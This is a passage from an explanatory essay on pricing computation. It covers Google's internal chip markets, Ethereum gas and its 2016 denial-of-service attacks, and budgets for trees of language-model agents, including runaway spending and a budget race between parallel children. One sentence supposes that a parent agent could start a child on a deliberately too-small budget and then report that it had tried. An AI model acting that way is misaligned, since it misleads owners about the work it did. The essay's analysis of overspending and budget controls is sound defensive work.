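4. The program repeats the last two steps until no resource is short. All winners then pay the same price per unit.

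Suppose a crowded cluster has 60 units for sale at a reserve price of $12 each, and an idle one has 200 units at $5. A team that can use either cluster buys its 50 units in the idle one at $5. Two other teams each need 40 units in the crowded cluster, one with a limit of $600 and the other with a limit of $800. Together they want 80 units, more than the 60 for sale, so the price rises. The poorer team drops out just above $15 a unit. The richer one gets its 40 units for slightly more than $600, and 20 units remain unsold because no bidder wants so few. The poorer team can now see from the prices what it could save by making its software portable.

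Teams responded much as Google had hoped. Most bids were for space in underused clusters, and most offers to sell came from overused ones. Some large teams sold their quota where prices were highest and moved out. Others paid a large premium to keep growing in a crowded cluster, presumably because moving would have cost them more. The median gap between a winning bid and the final price fell from 0.9 percent to 0.09 percent over the last three auctions, so teams were learning to predict prices. The share of trades that went through showed no similar trend, going from 59 percent to 88 and then to 50.

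Stokely and colleagues report significant improvements in overall utilisation but give no figures for utilisation before and after the auctions. There is good evidence that prices influenced where teams asked for space, but weaker evidence on how much capacity this saved.

Some teams also found they could profit by trading from one auction to the next as prices diverged between clusters, which earned them budget dollars without producing anything for Google. The company responded by redesigning its budgeting to encourage thrift and discourage hoarding and overestimating.

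### Prices at Google after 2009

Google continued to price computing internally, though what happened to the auctions is not well documented. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (2015) describes the system that runs most of the company's jobs. Teams bought quota in advance, high-priority quota cost more, and Borg rejected any job whose team had too little quota. Capacity planning, done outside Borg, determined the price and availability of quota at each site. That November, Fortune (2015), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Google's parent company would charge its "moonshot" teams for using Google's internal resources.

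Google Brain, one of the company's AI labs, gave each researcher credits to spend on chips, and the price of the chips moved with demand. Two former employees described this in a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026). Google merged Brain with DeepMind in 2023, and current and former employees say that computing power now goes mostly to high-priority projects such as the Gemini models. A pool for individual researchers remains, but it shrinks whenever the company trains a large model. In 2024 one such training run led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter.

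Google has nevertheless used a market on a much larger scale. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that allocates several hundred thousand AI chips among teams across all of Google's business units. It recalculates prices about once a minute. Users queue their jobs as before, and software calculates the bids from each team's balance, its income and the order of its queue. Users can set a maximum price for a job, but most rely on the defaults.

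A team may bid only at a rate its balance could sustain for 120 minutes. The rule is meant to steady prices and prevent abuse, but it would also slow a runaway agent. With 1,200 credits and no income, a team can spend at most 10 credits a minute, and the limit falls as the balance does. Even if it always bid the maximum, it would have about 60 percent of its credits left after an hour, whereas the accounting agent spent $50,000 in less time than that.

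Sivan and colleagues compare two pools of similar size that use the same popular type of chip.

| Percent of chips | Quota Marketplace | Conventional pool |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied | 93 | 75 |
| Occupied by work with no assigned priority | 6 | 34 |
| Occupied by prioritised work | 87 | 42 |

Google didn't assign teams to these pools at random, and the market suits training jobs that can tolerate interruption, so part of the gap may come from the kind of work in each pool. Occupancy also doesn't measure whether the work was worthwhile, since a training job stuck in a loop occupies its chips as fully as a useful one.

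### Why such markets stayed rare

Shneidman and colleagues argued in 2005, when Mirage was six months old, that the case for markets had become stronger. Earlier schedulers were designed to keep machines busy, but machines on shared research networks were already busy, and the hard question was whose work should run. A market settles this by making users reveal how much they want something. It can also handle requests for bundles of resources, and it gives owners a reason to add machines if the currency buys something they want. Earlier markets had never been tested on real users with conflicting needs. By 2005 real demand was plentiful, operating systems could enforce an allocation, and solvers could handle much larger auctions.

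They expected the main obstacles to lie outside the auction. A community that adopts a market has to say openly who it wants to favour, which many would rather avoid. Users have to predict how much memory or time a job will need before they run it. They also have to put a value on four hours of processor time a week before a deadline, which few have ever tried to do. If this is too much trouble, people may prefer a queue or a lottery even when a market would serve them better.

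Virtual currency creates further problems. Heavy users run out, hoarders and people who leave take currency out of circulation, and every newcomer's starting credit reduces the value of everyone else's. Shneidman and colleagues suggested using real money, which people already understand. They expected researchers to object that richer groups would outbid poorer ones, and replied that research grants already have a similar effect.

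*Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* gives another argument for bidding. If a system asks users how important their work is, some will exaggerate, which gives honest users a reason to exaggerate too. An administrator could correct for this by hand, but that is slow, expensive and prone to error.

The best evidence for the worry about inconvenience comes from Bellagio, which the Mirage researchers ran on PlanetLab, a worldwide network of more than 800 machines. Every PlanetLab user had a free share of each machine's processor. Bellagio sold larger shares, up to about three times the normal size. It received 23 bids after its release in February 2005 and closed that summer. AuYoung and colleagues blame the free alternative, and add that extra processor time did little for experiments that were short of memory or disk bandwidth. Mirage had no free alternative, since bidding was the only way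 to get a mote. Even there, about 10 percent of bids came from users who could not wait an hour for the next auction. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* therefore proposes a "buy-it-now" option, which lets users pay a premium for immediate access.

AWS began auctioning spare capacity for real money in 2009, but in 2017 it replaced the auctions with prices that it sets itself and changes gradually, according to Rackspace's *History of Spot Instances*. (Rackspace sells auctioned capacity, so it has an interest in the comparison.) Google's newer market also spares its users most of the bidding. Both cases fit the prediction that ease of use would matter more than the design of the auction. They also suggest that the difficulty arose partly because the bidders were human, so software agents that bid for themselves might not share it.

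Rules without money remain the main alternative. One such rule, Karma, gives chips to whoever has used the least so far. Sivan and colleagues object that it treats all requests as equally valuable. Suppose two teams want the same chip today, one for a minor test and the other for a product launch. If the first team has used less in the past, Karma gives it the chip. With credits, the first team could save its budget for a day when it has something important to run.

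### Who gets the first credits

In all these systems, somebody outside the market decides how much each bidder starts with. Bellagio gave each site 100 credits for every machine it had contributed, so balances ranged from 100 to 2,200. It later changed how it shared its revenue to reward the owners of the machines that users wanted most. Mirage's administrator gave the host's researchers twice as much as everyone else. A group with a good idea but no machines would have done badly under Bellagio's initial rule, as would an outsider with an urgent deadline under Mirage's.

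In Google's market, company administrators give each business unit a market weight, and the unit issues credits to its own teams. If a unit with weight W issues C credits per hour, each credit is worth W/C in the wider market. Issuing more credits can't increase the unit's total purchasing power, just as issuing more tickets in one of lottery scheduling's currencies can't increase that currency's share of the processor.

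Sivan and colleagues count it as an advantage that credits are "not zero-sum". An administrator can give one team more without deciding which team should lose chips, but other teams still lose some. If a unit has a weight of 300 and ten teams each receive 100 credits an hour, each team can spend 30 global units. If the administrator doubles one team's income, that team can spend 54.5 units and the other nine drop to 27.3 each. Nobody has to tell those nine teams, which makes the decision easier to make and harder to challenge.

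Allotments can also become a bargaining tool. Anna Goldie, a former DeepMind researcher, told Bloomberg that the company offered her more computing power to stay. Andrew Dai, who also left Google, said that researchers who want more computing power often choose short-term questions that might improve the next Gemini model, because leaders find those easier to justify. A market can't correct for this, because bids count only in proportion to the credits behind them.

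### Hoarding and spending before expiry

*Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* reports that many teams bought more quota than they needed, to protect themselves from a shortage if their applications grew. Google responded by selling more low-priority quota than it had machines for, which is the same overbooking described earlier for Linux control groups.

Fixed allotments also encourage teams to hold on to chips they don't need, for fear of not getting them back. Quota Marketplace charges teams for the chips they occupy, so giving up a chip saves credits that the team can spend later. This removes one reason to hoard chips, but teams can hoard credits instead.

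Mirage taxed savings to discourage hoarding, but the tax also tempted projects to spend credits on experiments of little value. A project with 100 credits above its baseline would have only about 12 of them left after a week, so spending all 100 today on a marginal experiment would leave it only about 12 credits poorer for a deadline next week. If the motes are idle, the tax is meant to encourage this spending. If another project needs them today, the marginal experiment needlessly raises the price. A lower tax would weaken the temptation, but it would also let a project that had been idle for months buy up the whole testbed in deadline week.

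According to Goldie, some researchers at Google Brain got around both the expiry and the scarcity of credits by pooling them and using those of teammates who were asleep or on vacation. Pooling made use of idle credits without a tax. It also meant that individual allotments capped only the group's total use, not each person's.

A child agent near the end of its task has less reason to save than a Mirage project because it has no later deadline to save for. Any budget it doesn't spend is worth nothing to it. Returning the remainder to the parent preserves the tokens for other work, but it gives the child a reason to save only if its instructions or rewards favor saving.

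## Ethereum gas: prepaid computation among adversaries

Administrators knew the bidders in Mirage and Google's markets and could ask them to stop. Ethereum, a public network launched in 2015, sells computation to anonymous users, some of whom have tried to break it.

Ethereum is a network of thousands of computers, called nodes, that each keep a copy of the same ledger. The ledger records how much ether, the network's currency, every account holds. About every 12 seconds, the network adds a block of new transactions, and each node checks the block by running the transactions itself. A smart contract is a program stored in the ledger with its own account and storage. For example, a contract could take bets on a football match and pay the winners. Anyone can run a contract by sending it a transaction, and contracts can call one another.

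A single contract with an endless loop could therefore stall every node. The nodes can't screen out all such contracts before running them because, as Alan Turing proved in 1936, no procedure can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. Ethereum instead charges for each operation in gas, a unit of computation that the sender pays for in ether. *Running on Fumes* (2018) explains that operations cost more gas if they need more computing or storage. If a loop uses 16 gas per lap and the sender has bought 1,000,000 gas, it stops after at most 62,500 laps, even if it would otherwise run forever.

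KeyKOS meters counted processor time, but Ethereum can't do this because all nodes must reach the same result. If each node stopped a contract after one second, fast nodes would get further than slow ones and their ledgers would differ. Ethereum instead charges gas according to a fixed schedule, such as 3 for an addition and 20,000 for storing a value in a new slot. The gas count is then the same on every machine, but it reflects the real work only as accurately as the schedule does.

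### One transaction, step by step

Suppose a sender calls a contract with a gas limit of 100,000 and a gas price of 20 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit.

1. Before running anything, the network withdraws the price of the full limit, which is 0.002 ether. If the account holds less than that, the transaction doesn't run.
2. The network deducts a flat 21,000 gas, which every transaction pays.
3. Before each operation, it deducts that operation's price from the remaining gas.
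4. If the contract finishes after using 62,000 gas in all, the network returns the price of the other 38,000, which is 0.00076 ether.
5. If the gas runs out first, the network reverses every change the contract made, and the sender gets nothing back.

This is a reservation followed by a settlement. The sender pays even if the transaction fails, because the nodes have already done the work. *Speculative Denial-of-Service Attacks in Ethereum* (Yaish, Qin and colleagues, 2024) explains that this rule is meant to prevent denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it is unusable. If failures were free, an attacker could endlessly send computations designed to run out of gas.

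The reversal makes a hard cap fairly safe. If the betting contract runs out of gas halfway through paying 50 winners in one transaction, none of them is paid, and somebody can try again with a higher limit. An owner who stops an agent halfway usually can't undo its work this way, because the emails it has sent and the servers it has rented are outside any ledger.

### Calls as a small agent tree

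When one contract calls another, it passes on some of its gas and waits for the result. The called contract can make further calls, so a single transaction can produce a tree of calls. All the gas in the tree comes from the limit set at the root, and each child's unused gas goes back to its caller, so the conservation rule holds. If a child runs out, the network reverses the child's changes and returns an error, and the caller can continue with its remaining gas.

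Until 2016, as RareSkills recounts, a caller could pass all its remaining gas to the contract it called. The only limit on how deeply calls could nest was a fixed 1,024 levels. At 40 gas per call, an attacker could fill nearly all the levels for about 41,000 gas and then call a betting contract at the last one. The contract's payment to a winner was also a call, so it exceeded the limit and failed however much gas remained. If the contract didn't check for errors, it would then record the bet as paid.

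Buterin (2016), in *EIP-150*, changed the rule. (Vitalik Buterin is a founder of Ethereum, and an EIP is an Ethereum Improvement Proposal.) A caller with N gas left can now pass on at most N − ⌊N/64⌋, so it keeps about 1/64. If nothing else consumes gas, the amount that reaches depth d from G at the root is

G × (63/64)^d

If a call starts with 1,000,000 gas, 984,375 reaches the first level and about 207,000 reaches depth 100. The amount halves about every 44 levels, so an attacker who doubles the starting gas gains only about 44 more levels. Each call also uses a fixed amount of gas, so the gas runs out well before level 1,024. Buterin estimated a practical maximum of about 340 levels, and a formula in *EIP-7686*, an Ethereum improvement proposal, gives 537 for a limit of 30 million gas. Even so, MegaETH, a network that runs Ethereum contracts with much larger gas limits, found passing on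 about 98.4 percent at each level too generous and lets callers pass on at most 98 percent.

The retained share lets a caller handle a child's failure. If the child wastes everything it receives, a caller that started with 1,000,000 gas still has 15,625, enough to record the error or try something that uses less gas. The amount retained shrinks with each nested call. At depth 100, a caller keeps only about 3,200 gas, less than the 5,000 it typically takes to change one stored value.

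The rule doesn't protect the child's siblings either. Ethereum runs calls one after another, so if the first child uses up all 984,375 gas, the second can get at most about 15,400. To prevent this, the caller has to give the first child a lower limit, as with escrow.

A dishonest sender can also exploit the retained share. Suppose a contract runs other people's jobs, each a call that needs 650,000 gas, and then uses 10,000 gas to mark the job as done. A sender who wants a job to fail can supply just enough gas that 640,000 remain when the contract makes the call. The job gets 630,000 and fails, but the contract still marks it as done with the 10,000 it kept. The contract's author can prevent this by having the contract check the remaining gas before the call and the result afterwards. A parent agent could similarly start a child on too small a budget and then report that it had tried.

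### The attacks of 2016

On 22 September 2016, in *The Ethereum network is currently undergoing a DoS attack*, Wilcke (2016) urgently warned miners, who assembled the blocks at that time, that an attacker's transactions were calling EXTCODESIZE about 50,000 times per block. This operation looks up the size of another contract's code, which can force a node to read from its disk, but it cost only 20 gas. The lookups in a block therefore cost about 1,000,000 gas, or 0.02 ether at a gas price of 20 gwei, roughly a quarter of a dollar at the time.

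For that money, the attacker could keep every node busy for 20 to 60 seconds per block, according to *Transaction spam attack* (Buterin, 2016). The network produced blocks at a third to a half of its normal rate but never stopped completely.

None of these transactions exceeded its gas limit. The meter worked as intended, but the limit was nearly useless because 20 gas was far too little for a disk read. An agent's token budget can fail in the same way. If it takes 200 tokens to request a search that occupies the owner's database for ten minutes, an agent can do a lot of damage without exceeding a small budget.

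The quickest defence was to lower the limit on total gas per block, which miners set by voting. Buterin asked them to cut it by about two thirds, to 1.5 million, which would reduce the longest time needed to check a block by a similar factor. Three weeks later the attacks were continuing, and Swende (2016), in *Announcement of imminent hard fork for EIP150 gas cost changes*, asked for a limit of 500,000. Lowering the limit works even if nobody knows which operation is underpriced, but it also leaves less room for honest users' transactions.

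The attacker had also found that SELFDESTRUCT, an operation that deletes a contract, cost nothing and could be used to create empty accounts. According to ethos.dev, the attacker created about 19 million of them, and every node had to store them. EIP-150 changed the prices on 18 October.

| Operation | Old price in gas | New price in gas |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the size of a contract's code | 20 | 700 |
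| Look up an account's balance | 20 | 400 |
| Read a stored value | 50 | 200 |
| Call another contract | 40 | 700 |
| Delete a contract | 0 | 5,000 |

With the block gas limit of 5.5 million that Buterin recommended alongside these prices, a block could hold at most about 7,900 code-size lookups, compared with 275,000 at the old price.

The higher price for calls is also one reason for the 1/64 rule. Many existing contracts calculated how much gas to pass on by subtracting 40, the old price of a call, from their remaining gas. At the new price of 700, all of those calls would have failed, so Buterin made the network pass on the permitted maximum whenever a contract requests more.

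The attacks continued after the repricing, as CoinDesk's *Ethereum Forks But Blockchain Attacks Keep On Coming* reported the next day. A second upgrade, on 22 November, adjusted more prices and let nodes delete the empty accounts. Two days later the network split because one of the two main node programs failed to restore an empty account after the transaction that removed it ran out of gas. Developers soon repaired the split, but it showed how hard the reversal rule is to implement correctly. An audit in early 2015 had already discussed gas economics, so the pricing problem was not a complete surprise.

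### Charging before the work

By 2019, 700 gas was also too little for a lookup, because the ledger had grown and each lookup took more disk reads. That October, three researchers privately showed the developers a program that used 10 million gas and kept a node busy for 38 to 50 seconds with code-size lookups. A version using a related operation, priced at 400 gas, took up to 90 seconds. They ran the program only on individual nodes, not on the live network. *Dodging a bullet* (Swende and Szilagyi, 2021) disclosed the problem a year and a half later, once the network had a defence.

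The attack looked up accounts that don't exist, so the first proposed defence was a penalty for such lookups. But a node has to do the lookup before it can tell whether the penalty applies, and by then the contract may not have enough gas left to pay. Szilagyi found a way to exploit this. Suppose the penalty is 2,000 gas. An honest contract pays 2,700 for a failed lookup, including 700 for the lookup itself. An attacker calls a child, which costs 700, and gives it 800 gas. The child does the lookup, can't pay the penalty and fails. The attacker has spent only 1,500 gas and can do the same with another child.

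Developers replaced the penalty with a higher price for a contract's first access to an item, and made repeated access cheap. The network can charge this price before the lookup. The change took effect in April 2021 and made the attack about five times weaker. A faster way for nodes to store accounts made it another ten times weaker. In the developers' tests, the two changes together cut the time to process 25 million gas from 14.3 seconds to 0.3. Ordinary users paid less than 1 percent more.

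An agent tree has the same weakness if it charges children after their model calls. A parent could start a series of children with nearly empty budgets, and each could make one expensive call that it can't pay for and then fail. Reserving the maximum cost of each call before it runs prevents this.

Yaish and colleagues describe computation that Ethereum doesn't charge for. The operators who assemble blocks run more transactions than fit in one, to find out which are worth including. The network charges only for transactions in a block, so the senders of the rest pay nothing. An attacker can exploit this by sending transactions that take a lot of computation but are unlikely to be included. Some of the work happens before the network charges for it, so the gas limit can't protect the machines that do it.

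### Gas tokens

Ethereum charges once for storage, and its nodes then keep the data indefinitely. The network used to refund 15,000 gas for clearing a storage slot and 24,000 for deleting a contract, up to half the gas the transaction had used. The refunds were meant to encourage the deletion of unneeded data, but traders turned them into a product.

*Fundamentals of Gas Tokens* (Decourcy, 2021) explains how gas tokens worked. When gas was cheap, a trader created thousands of tiny contracts that could do nothing except delete themselves. When gas was expensive, the trader deleted them during another transaction to get a discount on its fee. Each contract backed a token, so people could also buy and sell the right to the discount.

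Suppose creating a dummy contract takes 40,000 gas at 20 gwei, which costs 0.0008 ether. Deleting it when gas costs 100 gwei saves 24,000 gas, or 0.0024 ether, minus a small amount for the deletion. The trader profits even though the network has done extra, useless work. In many weeks, gas tokens accounted for more than half of all contracts created and deleted on Ethereum.

Gas tokens obeyed the conservation rule, because creating a dummy always took more gas than deleting it gave back. The problem was timing. Blocks have a gas limit because nodes can do only so much work in 12 seconds, and they can't save unused capacity for later. A participant in the discussion of *EIP-3322*, a proposal for storing gas more efficiently, compared this to a toll road, where empty lanes at night don't help at rush hour. Because refunds also reduced the gas counted toward a block's limit, a block could contain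 nearly twice the work the limit allowed.

*EIP-3529* (Buterin and Swende, 2021) removed the refund for deleting contracts, cut the refund for clearing storage to 4,800 gas, and capped total refunds at a fifth of the gas used. Buterin and Swende chose 4,800 because a transaction must spend at least that much gas to read and change the slot it clears. A transaction now spends at least as much gas earning a refund as it gets back, so nobody can profit from storing refunds, and gas tokens became worthless.

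This weakened the incentive to clean up. Under the old refund, leaving unneeded data in a slot made sense only if the owner was at least 88 percent sure of using the slot again. Buterin and Swende put the new threshold at 28 percent. They accepted the weaker incentive because the refunds had produced far less cleaning up than hoped. Drexler and Miller's rent would have dealt with abandoned data directly.

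Giving agents extra budget for closing subagents they no longer need creates the same problem, since an agent could start subagents just to close them. Returning a child's unspent escrow is safe because the parent never gets back more than it put in.

### Repricing in 2026

Ethereum last adjusted its prices for storage operations in 2021, and the ledger has grown considerably since then. Users also want more room in each block. An upgrade in December 2025 raised the default block limit to 60 million gas, according to Chainstack, and in May 2026 *Soldøgn Interop Recap* (Beiko, 2026) reported that developers had agreed on a limit of at least 200 million after the next upgrade, Glamsterdam. A higher limit makes every pricing error more dangerous, because an attacker can fit more of the underpriced operation into a block.

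Developers are therefore raising the prices for creating and accessing stored data in Glamsterdam, and they now use benchmarks to find other underpriced operations. One such review, *Compute operations to reprice in EIP-7904* (Silva, 2026), ran each test several times to filter out random variation. This approach is more systematic than in 2016, when developers were repricing operations during an attack.

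Glamsterdam also adds a separate meter for data that nodes have to keep permanently. *EVM Workloads in the Wild* (2026) explains that a single unit works badly because a limit per block restrains short bursts of computation, but stored data accumulates for years. A limit tight enough to slow the accumulation wastes computing capacity, and a looser one can let a few busy contracts add a great deal of permanent data in one day. Reactive Network's *Glamsterdam Gives Ethereum a Second Gas Meter* gives the proposed charge for new data as 1,530 gas per byte, compared with 200 today for a contract's code.

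Higher prices can break contracts that worked before. In August, the Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) reported that when developers replayed old transactions under the new prices, most gave the same result, and many of those that failed only needed a higher gas limit. A few failed even with a higher limit, often because a contract's code specified a fixed amount of gas. A common way of sending ether, for example, gives the recipient exactly 2,300 gas. If the recipient's code needs 2,000 today and 3,000 after the upgrade, the payment will fail, and the sender can't fix it by buying more gas.

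Developers postponed a test of the upgrade in October to investigate these contracts, then decided in November to go ahead without changing the design. Ethereum Foundation (2026) lists the test for 15 December on Hoodi, a network for trying out upgrades. As of late November, developers had not yet set a date for Ethereum itself, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

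Ethereum's developers must therefore choose between letting gas charges drift away from the resources that operations use, which makes attacks easier, and correcting them, which breaks programs that relied on the old charges. Owners of agent trees face a milder version of this problem. If a new model uses twice as many tokens for the same task, every budget written into an agent's instructions becomes too small.

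### The base fee and the rich caller

The price list determines how much gas an operation uses, but the price of gas in ether depends on demand. Until 2021, as Roughgarden (2020) explains, senders bid for space under the same rule as in Mirage, where winners paid what they had bid. Buterin, Conner and colleagues (2019), in *EIP-1559*, proposed a base fee that everyone pays and that the network recalculates after each block. Blocks now have a target of half the maximum size. If b is the base fee, g the gas used in the latest block and T the target, the next base fee, as *Exponential EIP-1559* (2022) gives it, is

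b × (1 + (1/8) × (g − T)/T)

Suppose the base fee is 8 gwei and the target is 30 million gas, half of today's limit. A block that uses 45 million is 50 percent over the target, so the fee for the next block rises by an eighth of that, or 6.25 percent, to 8.5 gwei. A full block would raise it to 9 gwei, and an empty one would lower it to 7. Senders can add a tip to get in sooner, but most of the time they can accept the posted price or wait. The network destroys the base fee, so block producers can't secretly hand it back to favoured customers.

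This makes it very expensive to keep blocks full. If the price started at 8 gwei, someone who filled every block for ten minutes would pay about 0.5 ether for the first block. The price would rise by an eighth with each block, so all 50 blocks would cost about 1,400 ether.

The base fee stays constant while each block uses exactly the target amount of gas, so a rich caller can keep buying the whole target without driving up the price. If other users won't pay more than 100 gwei per unit of gas, the caller can buy the target of 30 million gas in every block at just above that price, for about 3 ether per block. That comes to some 21,600 ether a day, which almost nobody would spend, but nothing in the gas mechanism prevents it. The base fee keeps average total use near the target, regardless of how that use is divided among senders.

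A runaway agent can cause its owner a loss even if it holds little ether. The gas limit applies to each transaction separately, so the agent can keep spending by sending more. If an agent stuck in a loop sends a transaction with a fee of 0.002 ether in every block, it spends 14.4 ether a day without exceeding any limit. As in the agoric markets, only an empty account stops it, so the owner has to give the agent a separate account holding no more ether than they are willing to lose.

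## Budgets handed from parent to child among language-model agents

Ethereum's nodes run each contract themselves, so they can price an operation before carrying it out. The owner of a language-model agent can't do this, because the provider runs the model, counts the tokens and reports the cost after the call. Anyone who wants to refuse a call in advance has to estimate its cost. Many agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, have skipped this estimate or got it wrong.

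### Sixty-three overruns in 21 frameworks

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to April 2026 in which agents ran up costs that their users hadn't intended. Khan, an independent researcher, found them on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. The search covered projects with at least 1,000 stars (bookmarks from users) that had a setting for costs or tokens, or a report of runaway spending. Khan searched their fault reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 that stated a loss, explained a mechanism or contained an admission from maintainers. In 63 of these, a user described an actual overrun, and in another 28, a maintainer acknowledged that a limit was missing or broken. Of the rest, 14 were requests for a limit and 5 were borderline.

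A second rater, who had not seen the catalogue, then independently labelled the reports as fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' comments or feature requests. The two raters agreed on 89 percent of the reports. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.84. But the figure of 63 comes from different categories, so the high agreement doesn't directly confirm it. The two bug labels together cover 82 of the 110 reports. Khan also warns that unfixed bugs and feature requests were the hardest to tell apart.

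Khan sorted the reports by mechanism as well.

| Main mechanism | Reports |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 |
| Context that keeps growing | 13 |
| Storage that keeps growing | 13 |
| No working budget | 12 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 |
| Provider settings silently dropped | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

These counts are a rough guide, since kappa was 0.44 here. Many reports fit more than one row. In one, the framework ignored a user's attempt to turn off retries, so the report describes both a retry loop and a dropped setting.

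Most of the losses were much smaller than the $50,000 ledger case. The largest of these was about $2,150. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days because of a bug in how the program condensed long conversations. In another report, a single image encoded as text came to 254,201 tokens, 31 times the model's input limit. Maintainers fixed some of the bugs within a day or two, but at least one user had already lost money because of them.

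The catalogue shows that overruns recur in projects that different people built independently. It can't show how common they are, because Khan chose projects partly for having had such failures and has no count of the users who never had one. It also leaves out closed products and anything companies did not disclose. The number of reports rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but far more people were using agents by then. Khan also checked 20 popular agent projects chosen without first looking for cost problems, and found similar reports in 12 of them. Only one person rated those reports, often from just the title and first comment.

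### Agent Contracts

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) begins with a much larger loss. Two of a team's four research agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, which cost $47,000. The team had no alerts or limits. The spending averaged about $178 an hour, so even an alert that arrived a day late would have saved some 90 percent of the money.

Ye and Tan propose giving each agent a contract with seven parts. The examples here are for an agent that reviews code.

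| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs | A code repository and the number of the proposed change |
| Outputs | A summary, a list of faults and a verdict, at a minimum quality |
| Skills | Reading code and running tests, but not making payments |
| Resources | 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 web searches and $5 |
| Time | Ten minutes from activation |
| Success criteria | Weighted conditions that must together reach a threshold |
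| Termination conditions | A resource or the time runs out, somebody cancels, or an error is unrecoverable |

Running out of any one resource ends the contract, so an agent with 90,000 tokens left still stops when its web searches are gone.

A parent can write contracts for its children under the conservation rule, which requires the children's budgets for each resource to add up to no more than the parent's. Ye and Tan suggest holding back a reserve of 10 to 15 percent for coordination and surprises. The parent can divide the rest equally or according to estimated task difficulty, or it can let the children request what they need, with a cap on each request.

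Suppose a parent has 100,000 tokens, keeps 10,000 in reserve, and judges three tasks to be in the ratio 3:2:1. The children get 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000. When a child finishes, whatever it hasn't used goes into a common pool:

pool = reserve + the sum of (budget − use) over the children that have finished

If the first child uses only 30,000 of its 45,000, the pool grows from 10,000 to 25,000. The parent can then raise the third child's budget from 15,000 to as much as 40,000 without changing the total. This arrangement, escrow with top-ups, makes a bad first estimate much less harmful.

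### What the experiments with contracts tested

In the main experiment, one agent wrote code and another tested it and asked for revisions. Each pair attempted 70 programming problems twice, once with a contract and once without.

| | With a contract | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 50,000 | None |
| Maximum rounds of revision | 3 | 6 |
| Prompts reported the remaining budget | Yes | No |
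| Average tokens used | 3,461 | 34,606 |
| Average model calls | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Problems solved | 52.9% | 60.0% |

The contracts cut token use by 90 percent, but the token budget can't have been the reason. The 70 runs with contracts averaged 3,461 tokens with a standard deviation of about 3,200, so no single run can have used more than about 30,000 tokens, and none reached the 50,000 cap. The savings must have come from the other differences between the two sets of runs, which were a tighter limit on rounds, a limit on calls and the prompts about the remaining budget. Halving the number of calls explains only part of the saving, because the average call also used about 80 percent fewer tokens. The prompts may have made the agents briefer, and fewer rounds would have left less history for the model to reread on each call, but the experiment can't separate these effects.

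The success rates correspond to 37 problems solved with contracts and 42 without. The difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. Runs with contracts still used about a ninth as many tokens per problem solved, and many owners would accept a lower success rate for that saving, even if the loss were real.

Another experiment tested delegation. Three agents (a researcher, an analyst and a report writer) worked through 50 topics, with budgets that could total at most 100,000 tokens. Ye and Tan report no violations of the conservation rule, but in one run an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the system stopped it.

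Both statements can be true because the software applies the conservation rule when it hands out the budgets, checking that they add up to no more than 100,000 tokens, which they did. It receives a model call's token count only when the call returns, so it can block the next call but can't stop the current one. If the other two agents had held the remaining 60,000 tokens and used them all, the tree would have consumed 116,000 tokens without a recorded violation. Ye and Tan acknowledge that a contract can't stop a single large call from exceeding the budget. However, their formula for the rule limits what the agents consume, and the experiment shows only that the allocations stayed within the limit.

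### The race between parallel children

Parallel children can exceed a shared budget in the same way that the 13-agent tree exceeded its cap. Khan reproduced this race with three children sharing a budget of 60 units (thousandths of a cent). Each call cost 23 units. Before calling the model, each child checked that the balance covered its estimated cost of 31 units.

| Step | Event | Recorded balance |
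|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first child checks the balance and calls the model | 60 |
| 2 | The second child checks the balance and calls the model | 60 |
| 3 | The third child checks the balance and calls the model | 60 |
| 4 | The first call returns, and the program deducts 23 | 37 |
| 5 | The second call returns, and the program deducts 23 | 14 |
| 6 | The third call returns, and the program deducts 23 | −9 |

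Khan's program used a common Python style that runs one piece of code at a time and switches to another whenever the current one has to wait, so the children never ran at the same instant. The program checked the budget before the wait and deducted from it afterward, so all three children read 60. The code looks correct when read from top to bottom, and it works in a test with one child.

An overshoot of 9 units is small, but it grows with the number of children. Twenty children would have spent 460 units from the same budget of 60. Khan attributes 11 of the 110 reports to this kind of delegation.

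The usual fix is a lock, which makes each child check the balance and deduct its reservation in one uninterrupted step. Khan compared a lock with a budget that the programming language protects from copying.

| Method | Budget | Calls allowed | Average spending | Trials over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared balance without a lock, in Python | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared balance with a lock, in Python | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
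| Budget split three ways, in Rust | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split three ways, in Rust | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared balance with a lock, in Rust | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

The last version had a much shorter prompt, so its one call used only 1 unit. Khan set the model to answer as predictably as possible, so the 30 trials of each method are close to one trial repeated. They show how the race works, but not how often it happens in practice.

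### A budget that the compiler won't copy

In the programming language Rust, each value has exactly one owner. If code passes a value to a new owner and then uses the old name for it, the compiler rejects the code before it can run.

Khan's library makes a budget a value of this kind. When a parent with a budget of 100 splits off 33 for a child, the split uses up the original budget and produces two new ones, of 67 and 33. If the programmer tries to spend from the original 100, give the child's 33 to a second child as well, or copy a budget, the program doesn't compile. Khan translated the faulty Python code into Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected all three. When a child finishes, the parent can merge what is left into its own budget. If the programmer forgets this step, the remainder is lost, but the total can't rise.

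Khan acknowledges that this doesn't produce better results than a lock. Both methods stayed within budget in every trial, and with a single agent, a four-line Python counter did as well as the library. The benefit is that a programmer can forget to use a lock, but a Rust program with the same mistake won't run.

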